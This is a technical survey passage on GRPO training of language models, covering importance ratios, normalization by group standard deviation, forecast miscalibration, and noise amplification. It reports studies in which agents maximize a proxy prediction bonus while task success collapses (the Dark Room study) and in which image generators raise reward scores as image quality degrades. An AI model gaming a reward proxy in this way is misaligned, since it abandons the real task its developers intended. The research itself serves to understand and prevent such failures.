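Training programs often make several updates from one batch of answers, so the model changes while the answers stay the same. There may be a mismatch even before the first update because, as Han and Hu point out, most systems use one program to write answers quickly and another to compute gradients, and the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters.

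The usual correction multiplies each answer's update by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. For a long answer, this ratio is a product of thousands of token ratios and can become very large. Programs therefore cap it, or use a separate ratio for each token as GRPO does. The baseline still cancels with exact ratios for whole answers, but generally not with capped ratios, because the weighted update directions no longer average to zero.

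Subtracting the group mean helps when ratios are capped for whole answers. Han and Hu show that it restores the property that adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the update. With capped ratios for each token, the average update still contains an extra term that can point away from higher reward.

Token ratios have another weakness. They support a guarantee that a small update improves on the model that generated the answers. Han and Hu note that if that model was worse than the one being trained, the update can make the trained model worse and still satisfy the guarantee.

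The choice of baseline affects what the model learns when the answers come from an older version of it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) analyzes a method from Meta that uses old answers and sets the baseline slightly below the group mean. Lowering the baseline by β adds β to every advantage, which amounts to also training the model to imitate all the answers, good and bad. This imitation has no effect on average if the current model generated the answers, but it pulls the model back toward an older version if that version generated them.

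In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove that, for a broad class of updates, off-policy policy gradient training leaves an already optimal model unchanged only if it uses either full importance ratios for whole answers or a KL penalty with one particular baseline. The group average is that baseline when each reward includes the penalty. Many developers omit the penalty, so they can't rely on the second option.

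It is unclear how much this matters in ordinary runs. When Bereket and Leskovec increased the updates per batch from one to ten in their simulation, the gap for mean-centered advantages rose only from 0.002 to 0.005. But their simulated answers were one token long, so small mismatches could not build up across tokens.

### Large steps and unlucky groups

The formula for the change in expected reward is an approximation for small steps. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) derives a minimum improvement for updates with standardized advantages. This guarantee weakens as the new model moves further from the old one, at a rate that depends on the model and the data, whereas the corresponding constants in PPO's guarantee are fixed.

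The proof also describes an average over many groups, and an update from a single group can lower the expected reward. If the three answers instead have probabilities 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80, the model is usually correct and its expected reward is 0.657. A group of two might contain only the two failures. Their mean reward is −0.85, so the less bad failure gets an advantage of +0.15, although its reward is far below the model's expected reward. A step of size 1 on this group lowers the expected reward to 0.638. An exact critic would have given both failures negative advantages.

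Such a group occurs only about four times in a thousand, and the other groups outweigh it when the learning rate is small. If the learning rate is large, one such group can change the model substantially before others correct it, and the changed model then generates the answers for the next step.

### Effects on other prompts

In the three-answer example, training affects only one prompt. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update from one can change the answers to another. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for the effect. After a small step of size η on answer y to prompt x, the log-probability of answer y′ to prompt x′ changes by about

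η · A(x, y) · [∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′)]

Here A(x, y) is the advantage, and the bracket contains the dot product of two directions of parameter change. Making y more likely makes y′ more likely if this product is positive, but less likely if it is negative, even when y′ is correct.

They then trained small models on about 40,000 math problems. Average accuracy on four tests rose steadily, but the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell, and after about 300 steps it was lower than before training. The trained model also gave less and less probability to correct solutions that the original model had written. On its own, this could mean that the model had come to prefer other correct solutions, but the fall in solvable problems suggests that it lost the ability to solve some of them.

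In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on one math problem at a time. After two problems, its score on MATH500 had risen from 72.6% to 74.0%, but its score on AIME 2025, a harder competition test, had fallen from 16.7% to 6.7%. Part of the fall may be chance, because it amounts to only three of the test's 30 problems, and the score rose back to 13.3% after a third training problem.

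Neither result contradicts the proof. Training adds up the updates from all the prompts in a batch, so on average it raises the expected reward over the whole set of training prompts. Performance on some of those prompts can fall if it rises more on others, and the proof does not cover tasks outside the set. A critic would not prevent these declines either, because the interference comes from the shared parameters.

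## How dividing by the spread changes what is optimized

Training on mean-centered advantages raises the expected reward on average, but standard GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This standard deviation differs between prompts, so dividing by it changes how much each prompt counts in training. With some reward functions, the division also changes which answer training favors for a single prompt.

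### The update for right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose a checker gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and k of the G answers in a group are correct. The mean reward is k/G, and the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Each correct answer then has a standardized advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ), and each wrong answer has −k/(Gσ). Write s₊ for the average of ∇ log π over the correct answers and s₋ for the average over the wrong ones. The update from this group is

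(1/G) · [ k · (G − k)/(Gσ) · s₊ − (G − k) · k/(Gσ) · s₋ ] = k(G − k)/(G²σ) · (s₊ − s₋) = σ · (s₊ − s₋)

The last step works because k(G − k)/G² is σ². Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The contrast s₊ − s₋ is the direction that favors correct answers over wrong ones, and σ determines how far the model moves in that direction. Without dividing by σ, the same calculation gives σ² · (s₊ − s₋).

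Dividing by the standard deviation therefore doesn't make all groups count equally. An evenly split group still has the largest multiplier, but its lead over lopsided groups shrinks. These are the multipliers for groups of eight:

| Correct answers | With division (σ) | Share of the maximum | Without division (σ²) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 66% | 0.109 | 44% |
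| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 87% | 0.188 | 75% |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 97% | 0.234 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.500 | 100% | 0.250 | 100% |

### The arcsine objective

Let p be the model's success rate on a prompt, the probability that it answers correctly. In a very large group, k/G is close to p, so σ² is close to p(1 − p). The update without division is then p(1 − p) · (s₊ − s₋), which equals ∇p, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. With division, the update is

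√(p(1 − p)) · (s₊ − s₋) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

Dividing the gradient of the success rate p by the spread √(p(1 − p)) gives the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), because the derivative of that function with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Over many prompts, GRPO with large groups therefore optimizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average success rate. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng.

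The arcsine function increases with p, from 0 at p = 0 to π at p = 1, so on a single prompt both objectives go up together. But the same improvement in success rate raises them by different amounts. The slope of the arcsine function is 2 at a success rate of 50%, about 4.6 at 5% or 95%, and about 10 at 1% or 99%.

Statisticians have long used this function to put proportions on a scale where they are equally noisy. If a model attempts a problem 64 times, the measured success rate has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points when the true rate is 50%, but only 1.2 points when it is 1%. After the transformation, the standard error is about 0.125 in both cases.

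### A trade between two prompts

One objective can rise while the other falls when training raises the success rate on one prompt and lowers it on another. Suppose the two success rates change as follows.

| | Before | After | Change in 2·arcsin(√p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.100 |
| Prompt B | 0.01 | 0.04 | +0.202 |
| Both | mean 0.255 | mean 0.245 | total +0.102 |

The average success rate falls by one percentage point, even though the arcsine objective that GRPO optimizes rises by about 0.10.

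Such a trade requires a conflict between the prompts. Let a and b be the lengths of the gradients of the two success rates, φ the angle between them, and w_A and w_B the slopes of the arcsine function, here 2 and 10. After a small GRPO step, the sum of the two success rates changes in proportion to

w_A·a² + w_B·b² + (w_A + w_B)·a·b·cos φ

This can be negative only if cos φ is below −2√(w_A·w_B)/(w_A + w_B), which is about −0.74, meaning that the parameter changes that help one prompt strongly hurt the other. If the gradients are at right angles, both success rates rise. But a real batch contains many prompts, and weaker conflicts between them can add up.

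Small groups also weaken the effect. With a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and produce no update. The average slope is the mean of σ over all possible groups, divided by p(1 − p). For groups of eight, this is about 2.6 at a success rate of 1% and 1.9 at 50%, instead of 10 and 2. By that measure, the trade in the table is a loss of about 0.02 with groups of eight and a gain of about 0.01 with groups of 16. The example therefore applies to larger groups, such as the groups of 64 answers that Shao and colleagues used.

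### How much weight moves on real problems

Bay and Yearick estimated the shift on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems. They took each problem's success rate from 64 attempts by another model, Llama-3.1-8B. They added up the multipliers p(1 − p) and √(p(1 − p)) over the collection, treating the contrast between correct and wrong answers as equally long on every problem.

| Success rate on the problem | Share of the total without division | Share with division |
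|---|---|---|
| Below 10% or above 90% | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| 40% to 60% | 22.8% | 17.5% |

These figures are for very large groups. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the share of the extreme problems rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

The same run had 6,000 prompts, with starting difficulties drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the quarter of prompts that had been hardest at the start was 0.99 with division by σ and 0.88 without it. Some of this gap may reflect faster training, because σ never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles the size of every update at a given learning rate. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so improving on one prompt could not make another worse. The run could therefore show whether extra weight on hard prompts helps those prompts, but not whether it harms others.

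### Forecasts of random outcomes

When rewards are right-or-wrong, dividing by the spread does not change the best answer to each prompt. This no longer holds when the outcome being predicted is random. Bereket and Leskovec, for example, rewarded yes-or-no forecasts with the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. This reward is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability earns the highest expected reward.

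The simulated data had 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had a true rate of yes answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the answer to each question was drawn at random using its category's rate. A minimal model, with adjustable parameters for each category, chose among 99 forecasts from 0.01 to 0.99.

The real data came from CRISPR experiments, in which biologists disturb a gene and measure how gene activity changes in individual cells. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, to predict whether disturbing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity. They used groups of four answers and tested the model on disturbed genes it had not seen in training.

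In the table below, calibration error is the gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. Its value for training without division was already given. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen yes case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no case. Accuracy depends only on whether each forecast was on the right side of 50%.

| | Calibration error | Ranking score | Accuracy |
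|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, with division | 0.239 | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Simulated data, without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gene experiments, with division | 0.292 | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Gene experiments, without division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

(An arrow leads from the score without division to the score with it.)

On the simulated data, training with standard GRPO led to predictions of 0.99 for categories with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for those below. This overconfidence did not show up in accuracy, because 0.99 and 0.6 are both above 50%.

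This happens because all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome, and the spread of their rewards depends on that outcome. For example, a question might have a true probability of 80%, with half the group's forecasts at 0.75 and half at 0.85.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.75 | Reward for 0.85 | Mean-centered advantage of 0.85 | Standardized advantage of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
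| Yes | 80% | −0.288 | −0.163 | +0.063 | +1 |
| No | 20% | −1.386 | −1.897 | −0.255 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.507 | −0.509 | −0.001 | +0.6 |

The higher forecast usually scores slightly better than the lower one and occasionally scores much worse. With mean-centered advantages, these gains and losses nearly cancel on average, and the lower forecast comes out very slightly ahead, as it should. Dividing by the spread makes the small gain and the large loss the same size, so the higher forecast is favored because it scores better more often. The same arithmetic favors 0.99 over 0.98, which is why the forecasts keep moving toward the extremes.

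Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended this analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k, and σₖ the standard deviation of the rewards when k happens. In a large group, standardized advantages push the forecasts toward a distorted target, which is proportional to

q(k) / (σₖ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target equals the true probabilities only if all the σₖ are equal. If likelier outcomes have smaller spreads, the target is more extreme than the truth, but in other cases it can be flatter or can shift probability from one outcome to another.

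Yes-or-no questions show two of these effects. When the forecasts lie close together around a value f, the spread after a no is f/(1 − f) times the spread after a yes. Ignoring ε, the odds of the distorted target are then the true odds multiplied by the current odds. If the true probability is 80%, the true odds are 4 to 1. For forecasts near 80%, the target is 16 to 1, or 94%, and it rises further as the forecasts approach it. For forecasts near 30%, the target is only 63%, which is flatter than the truth but still pulls them upward.

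Ye and colleagues also tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, a language model that searched a news archive and then forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They trained it with two proper scoring rules, the logarithmic score and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities. A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. These are the scores on 3,188 forecasts of later events:

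| Reward used in training | Brier score with division | Brier score without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with division appears to have made the forecasts worse on a fixed scale, while training without it improved them. The evidence for a decline is weaker than the evidence that division hurts, because the untrained model's 95% interval runs from 0.685 to 0.777 and, in the Brier-reward run, 121 unusable outputs received the worst possible score. The logarithmic-reward run had only 10 such outputs, so they can't explain its result. In both runs the forecasts became too certain, and again division made no significant difference to accuracy.

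### Reasons to divide

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for normalizing advantages on the practical grounds that very large advantages make updates too aggressive and very small ones make updates vanish. A single divisor for the whole batch can prevent both problems, but if the batch mixes math problems scored 0 or 1 with essays scored out of 100, the essays will still have far larger advantages. Dividing within each group puts the two tasks on the same scale.

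Division also gives more weight to prompts that the model rarely solves. In a large group, with the same contrast between correct and wrong answers, the update at a 1% success rate is about 25 times smaller than at 50% without division, but only five times smaller with division. Prompts with a 99% success rate get the same boost, although the model has almost no room to improve on them.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more theoretical defense based on curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. A long step can overshoot where curvature is high, so a standard rule in optimization is to make the step size inversely proportional to the curvature. In a simplified model, Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of its rewards. Prompts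 with a small spread can therefore tolerate longer steps, and dividing by the standard deviation lengthens their steps.

Ge and colleagues then compare guarantees on how fast training converges. GRPO has the better guarantee if 2.5 times the average standard deviation, taken over prompts and training steps, is below 1. That product ended at 0.28 and 0.45 in two of their training runs. Both guarantees only limit how slow training can be, so having the better one doesn't prove that GRPO trains faster. The proof also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are at right angles, which rules out the conflict between prompts A and B. In real training, they found that the gradients were nearly at right angles at first but became more entangled later.

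In their experiments, division worked better on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used groups of eight, repeated each run three times, and chose the learning rate that worked best without division.

| Divisor | GSM8K, easy problems | GSM8K, hard problems | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Batch's standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
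| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

Training with division reached higher average accuracy than training without it, even though only the latter optimizes average accuracy directly. An objective that differs from accuracy can still raise accuracy faster if it makes better use of each step. The difference appeared only after about 100 steps, when success rates on different prompts had diverged.

The three methods were statistically indistinguishable with a seven-billion-parameter model that already solved 68% of its training problems. Ge and colleagues point out that in groups of eight, the division can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5. The optimizer, the program that turns gradients into parameter changes, also cancels most of any rescaling that all prompts share. On a harder training set, division scored about six points higher than no division on a competition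 test, but Ge and colleagues ran each method only once.

Ge and colleagues also describe a way to keep the division without changing the objective, which is to select prompts with probability proportional to the standard deviation of their rewards. A prompt with half the spread of another gets twice the weight when selected but is selected half as often, so the average update again points toward a higher average success rate. On the largely solved training set, this variant reached 87.1%, compared with 86.1% without division and 85.9% with ordinary division.

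### Training without the group's divisor

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a "question-level difficulty bias". Its method, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also stops dividing by the length of each answer, which had weakened the penalty on long wrong answers. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 43.3% on the AIME 2024 competition. Dr. GRPO also stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer, which is consistent with the change to how it treats length. Because the method makes both changes at once, its results can't isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation.

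Other developers compute the divisor over the whole batch, so it is the same for every prompt and doesn't change the prompts' relative weights. The term "batch normalization" covers two procedures. Ge and colleagues still subtract each group's own mean and share only the divisor. The formula in *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques, computes both the mean and the divisor over the whole batch. Under that formula, a group of all correct answers has positive advantages if the rest of the batch did worse, so the advantages keep some information about the group's level. A decline that affects every prompt equally still cancels out.

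In the largest comparison, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, 2025) found little difference between dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on math problems, with 16 answers per group. They chose the batch version because it was theoretically sound and marginally better. By comparison, computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling on its success rate from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than their margin of error of 0.02.

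*Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on a reasoning model, describes a similar test of three options: dividing by the spread within each group, dividing by the spread within each small batch, and not dividing. The choice did not significantly affect performance or how quickly the answers grew longer. The developers chose small batches to avoid giving extra weight to easy and hard questions.

For problems with right or wrong answers, the divisor seems to matter less at this scale than one might expect from the arcsine formula. In forecasting, however, the division changes the best answer to each question, and comparing accuracy alone would not reveal the damage.

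## When nearly equal answers are treated as very different

Dividing by the group's standard deviation has its most extreme effect when that deviation is tiny. These two groups of four answers get the same standardized advantages:

| Raw rewards | Standard deviation | Mean-centered advantages | Standardized advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.801, 0.800, 0.800, 0.799 | 0.0007 | +0.001, 0, 0, −0.001 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
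| 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.283 | +0.4, 0, 0, −0.4 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

The answers in the first group are nearly equally good, but dividing by the group's standard deviation multiplies their reward differences by about 1,400, compared with about 3.5 in the second group.

When the answers in a group earn nearly equal rewards, a trivial difference between them can produce an update of ordinary size. The resulting advantages are no larger than usual. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that no standardized advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four answers and 2.65 for eight.

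A checker that returns only 1 or 0 can't produce a near tie. In a group of eight, the standard deviation of such rewards is either zero or at least 0.33. Near ties occur only with finer-grained rewards, such as a learned reward model's scores, a judge model's grades, or a checker's verdict plus a small bonus.

### Noise and small bonuses

Suppose a judge model's grades are typically off by 0.01 in either direction. In the group with rewards from 0.1 to 0.9, these errors account for about a tenth of a percent of the variance. If the true qualities are instead 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.799, the errors account for more than 99% of the variance, so they almost entirely determine which answer gets the highest grade. With mean-centered advantages, the near-tied group would have advantages of about 0.01 and would hardly affect training, but standardizing raises them to about 1.

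*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves that a fixed error in the rewards moves the standardized advantages further when the group's spread is smaller. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, derives a minimum amount of noise in the update for a prompt. Other things being equal, this minimum is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so it rises a hundredfold when the variance falls to a hundredth.

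Random errors favor different kinds of answers in different groups, so they tend to cancel out over many groups, though they still make training slower and less steady. A small bonus can be worse because it always favors the same kind of answer.

A checker might give 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.01 for a tidy layout. If one of four answers is correct and none is tidy, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73. If all four answers are wrong and one is tidy, the rewards are 0.01, 0, 0, 0, and the tidy answer also gets +1.73, as it would if the bonus were only 0.001.

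In a group with rewards of 1, 0.01, 0 and 0, the same bonus puts the tidy wrong answer's advantage only 0.02 above that of the untidy wrong answers. A bonus much smaller than the main reward therefore has a negligible effect only in groups where the main reward differs between answers. Its overall effect depends on how often all the answers in a group fail or all succeed.

The division can also give too little weight to a large difference. If a faulty reward function returns 100 for one answer in a group whose other rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the faulty score becomes +1.73 and the other three fall between −0.57 and −0.59. Training then hardly distinguishes the good answer from the poor ones. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on a planner for self-driving vehicles, reports a similar problem without any faulty scores. Groups with unsafe routes had a wider spread of rewards than groups with only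 safe ones, so dividing by the spread gave less weight to the groups that mattered most for safety. *Plan-R1* instead divides by the same fixed number for every group.

### What the small constant prevents

Most programs add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This table gives the advantage of the best answer in each of the two groups for different values of ε.

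| ε | Near-tied group | Wide group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 0.000001 | 1.412 | 1.414 |
| 0.0001 | 1.239 | 1.414 |
| 0.01 | 0.093 | 1.366 |

The constant noticeably reduces the amplification only if it is close in size to the group's standard deviation. When the two are equal, it halves the advantages. The usual values, such as 0.000001 or 0.0001, are too small to affect most near ties.

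A constant of 0.01 would have almost the same effect on the near-tied group as mean-centering and would barely change the wide group. But to choose this value, a developer has to know how large a reward difference is meaningful. The right value also depends on the units, because multiplying all the rewards by 100 makes the same ε a hundred times smaller relative to them. A constant large enough to suppress noise also suppresses small differences that are real.

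### The Dark Room study

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives the most direct example of relative success with absolute failure. The title refers to an old puzzle about theories that say the brain tries to minimize surprise: why doesn't a creature with that goal stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens?

The main experiments used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks by typing commands. The agent was Qwen3-4B, the same model that Bereket and Leskovec trained to forecast. It made four attempts at each task, with up to 50 steps per attempt. It received 10 points for a success and none for a failure, and lost 0.1 points for each invalid command. Early in training, the agent often failed all four attempts.

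A common remedy for such rare rewards is to give smaller ones along the way. At each step, the agent had to predict its next observation, including where it would be and whether it would see any objects. A program compared the prediction with what happened next and gave it an accuracy score Φ between 0 and 1. The bonus at step t was

λ · (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

with λ = 0.1. The bonuses in an attempt add up to λ times the last score minus the first, because everything in between cancels. Their total can never exceed 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success, so the bonus looks harmless.

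### Why a smaller bonus does not help

In a group where every attempt fails, the total reward of attempt i is

Rᵢ = C + λ·sᵢ − pᵢ

Here C is the task reward, which is the same for all the attempts, sᵢ is the attempt's total change in prediction accuracy, and pᵢ is its penalty for invalid commands. Subtracting the group mean removes C. If the bonuses vary much more than the penalties, the standard deviation is close to λ·σₛ, where σₛ is the standard deviation of the sᵢ. The standardized advantage is then

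λ·(sᵢ − s̄) / (λ·σₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ

and λ has disappeared. The agent gets the same update whether λ is 0.1 or 0.01.

The result holds only while λ·σₛ is much larger than both the spread of the penalties and the constant ε (0.000001 here). If λ is small enough, the penalties dominate and the update mainly rewards valid commands, but in both cases the update is unrelated to completing the task.

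The program standardized individual steps rather than the totals of whole attempts. It computed one mean and one standard deviation over all the steps of the four attempts, up to 200 numbers. The algebra is the same, but the limit on the total bonus no longer helps, because accuracy can rise and fall from step to step even if the changes nearly cancel over the attempt. A larger pool also allows more extreme standardized values. In groups where every attempt failed, Wang measured advantages of ±5 to ±9, compared with about ±0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation.

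### What happened to the agents

The table gives results for five ways of training the agent. "Late training" is the average of the last six checks during training, each on 32 games. The final test used 140 games.

| Prediction bonus | Division by the standard deviation | Success, late training | Success, final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes (ordinary GRPO) | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.0% | 0.7% |
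| Yes | No | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No | No | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Yes | Yes, but groups in which every attempt failed dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |

With both the bonus and the division, the success rate rose to 34.4% at step 25, began to fall at about step 45, and reached zero at step 85. A repeat run with a different random seed also ended at zero. Removing either the bonus or the division prevented the collapse. Dropping the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented it, but discarded 23% to 77% of the samples at each step.

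The collapse was self-reinforcing. Training favored the attempts whose predictions earned the most reward, and predictions are easiest in familiar places. The agent therefore explored less and succeeded less often, which produced more groups in which every attempt failed. In a run with groups of eight, the share of such groups rose from 50–60% to 100%.

Wang also replayed two smaller agents with 1.7 billion parameters each, one collapsed and one healthy. The collapsed agent solved nothing and usually repeated its previous command. It visited an average of 1.25 locations per game, compared with 4.6 for the healthy one. But it was the better behaved of the two when measured by command validity and format. Only 0.5% of its commands were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent, and all its predictions were in the required format.

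The run with the bonus but no division still subtracted the group mean, so its advantages also carried no information about the absolute level of success. Yet it did as well as ordinary GRPO, so losing that information was not enough to cause the collapse. The collapse also required the division, which gave a difference in prediction accuracy among failures as much weight as the difference between failure and success.

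Without division by the spread, the agent did about equally well with and without the prediction bonus. Wang then removed prediction from the reward and instead trained the model to reproduce the correct predictions as text. This brought a large gain, with success reaching 69.3% late in training, but training on random words in the same format reached 73.4%, so the gain did not come from learning to predict the game. In a model with eight billion parameters, training on the correct predictions drove success to zero in two of three runs. There was no prediction reward to amplify in those runs, so division by the spread is evidently not the only cause of such failures.

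### Variations on the experiment

Wang tested the algebra by training with three values of λ.

| λ | Typical extreme advantage | Success, late training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

Reducing the bonus tenfold made no visible difference. Larger groups didn't help either. Success fell to zero at step 135 with groups of eight and at step 80 with groups of 16. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters also collapsed, at steps 30 and 65 respectively.

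The collapse was "unrecoverable" in the sense that nothing Wang tried revived a collapsed agent within 50 to 120 further steps. In one run, Wang removed the division 70 steps after the first check with no successes. The advantages shrank to about 0.1 as expected, but success stayed at zero in 11 checks over the next 50 steps. Gradually lowering λ to zero also failed when the decline began before the bonus was gone. By the time the bonus was gone, every attempt failed, so the task reward no longer distinguished between attempts. Lowering λ to zero earlier, while success was still rising, prevented the collapse, and that run ended at 40.1% success.

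To isolate the effect of the bonus's content, a control replaced the accuracy scores with random numbers that varied by the same amount and that the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, about half the level of ordinary GRPO, but never settled at zero. Amplified noise was enough to hold the agent back, but a total collapse required a bonus that the agent could learn to earn. Even when amplified, such a bonus didn't always cause a collapse. Success was 28.1% with a reward for gains in prediction accuracy and 44.3% with a reward for recalling earlier observations.

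Wang turned the pattern into an early-warning rule with three conditions:

- The agent's choices have become less random.
- Its predictions are at least 95% accurate.
- Its attempts last at least 95% of the maximum length.

The rule's thresholds came from four collapsed runs. On 14 other runs, the rule detected all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, and raised one false alarm among the 11 runs that did not collapse. The false alarm is debatable, since that agent later scored only 38.6% on the final test. The rule was never checked against several later collapses, and it depends on signs specific to this kind of bonus.

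### How far the result extends

The same bonus also caused agents to fail in WebShop, a simulated online store that gives partial credit for a purchase. Success was 60.4% with ordinary GRPO, 1.0% with the bonus, and 59.4% with the bonus but without dividing by the standard deviation. This failure can occur even when partial credit gives the attempts in a group different task rewards, as long as those rewards vary little compared with the bonus.

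In ALFWorld, Wang also gave the bonus to agents trained with other methods. PPO with a critic, leave-one-out baselines without division, and standardization over the whole batch all avoided the collapse. A variant that forms additional groups from individual steps but still divides by each group's standard deviation did collapse. This suggests that the collapse comes from dividing by the spread within a group rather than from standardization in general.

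Most of these variants were run only once. Three runs of ordinary GRPO ended between 39.1% and 51.6%, so the ranking of the methods that did not drop to zero means little. The drop to zero is far larger than that spread and occurred in eleven runs.

Training used 32 attempts per step for 150 steps, a quarter of the usual budget for ALFWorld. Published GRPO agents with full budgets succeed on about 73% to 83% of tasks, though with other base models. A stronger agent would produce fewer groups in which every attempt fails, so the bonus may dominate training less often. All the agents came from one model family and received one style of prediction bonus. Pooling the steps also produced larger advantages than a group of four answers could, so the collapse may not be as fast in GRPO with one reward per answer.

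### Image generators

Near ties are also common when a reward model scores several similar images for one prompt. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with groups of eight images. When they used HPSv2, a reward model that predicts how much people will like an image, the scores kept rising during training, but the colors became increasingly saturated and image quality collapsed at around step 160. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark.

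Wang and colleagues blame what they call an "illusory advantage", in which the reward models give nearly identical scores to the images in a group and dividing by the small standard deviation σ turns minor biases into large advantages. They derive a factor of 1/σ in the gradient and conclude that the gradient grows as σ shrinks. But the differences between the rewards shrink along with σ, so the advantages keep their usual size. The share of the update that comes from the reward model's errors can still grow.

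Their remedy is to compare the images in pairs. A judge model decides which image in each pair is better, and the reward for an image is its win rate:

wᵢ = (number of comparisons that image i wins) / (G − 1)

The program then standardizes the win rates as usual. With eight images and a consistent ranking, the win rates before standardization are always 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0.

The table compares the results on two tests of how well images match their prompts and on ImageReward, a measure of image quality that was not used in training.

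| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 |

Training on HPSv2 scores raised the model's reward but lowered its results, measured on a fixed scale, on both tests of prompt-following. Its ImageReward score rose slightly and evidently did not reflect the oversaturation. On UniGenBench, which Wang and colleagues built themselves, Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each image against a list of requirements. Its verdicts matched the majority of five human judges in 83% of 400 sampled cases.

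The experiments don't establish that the division caused the decline, because Wang and colleagues didn't train a model on the same scores without dividing. That comparison was decisive in the Dark Room study. If HPSv2 gives higher scores to saturated colors, a method without division could learn to produce them too. The evidence for amplification is indirect. HPSv2 scores varied less within a group than UnifiedReward scores, and the images deteriorated earlier with HPSv2.

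Win rates don't remove the amplification either. Four images with scores of 0.801, 0.800, 0.799 and 0.798 get win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the same win rates they would get if their scores were far apart. Converting to win rates increases the spread before the division by exaggerating these small differences. It does stop one unusually high score from dominating a group, but the average win rate is 0.5 in every group, however good the images are.

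The row with converted scores separates the effects of the two changes in Pref-GRPO. Converting the UnifiedReward scores to win rates raised the UniGenBench result by 0.70 points, and switching to a judge that compares images directly added another 5.14. By this measure, most of the gain came from the better judge. Wang and colleagues put more weight on the change of objective because the conversion alone considerably reduced the drift toward dark images. Reversing a random 10% of the judge's comparisons lowered the UniGenBench result only to 67.92, so Pref-GRPO tolerated some judging errors. Comparing every pair increased the time needed to compute rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step.

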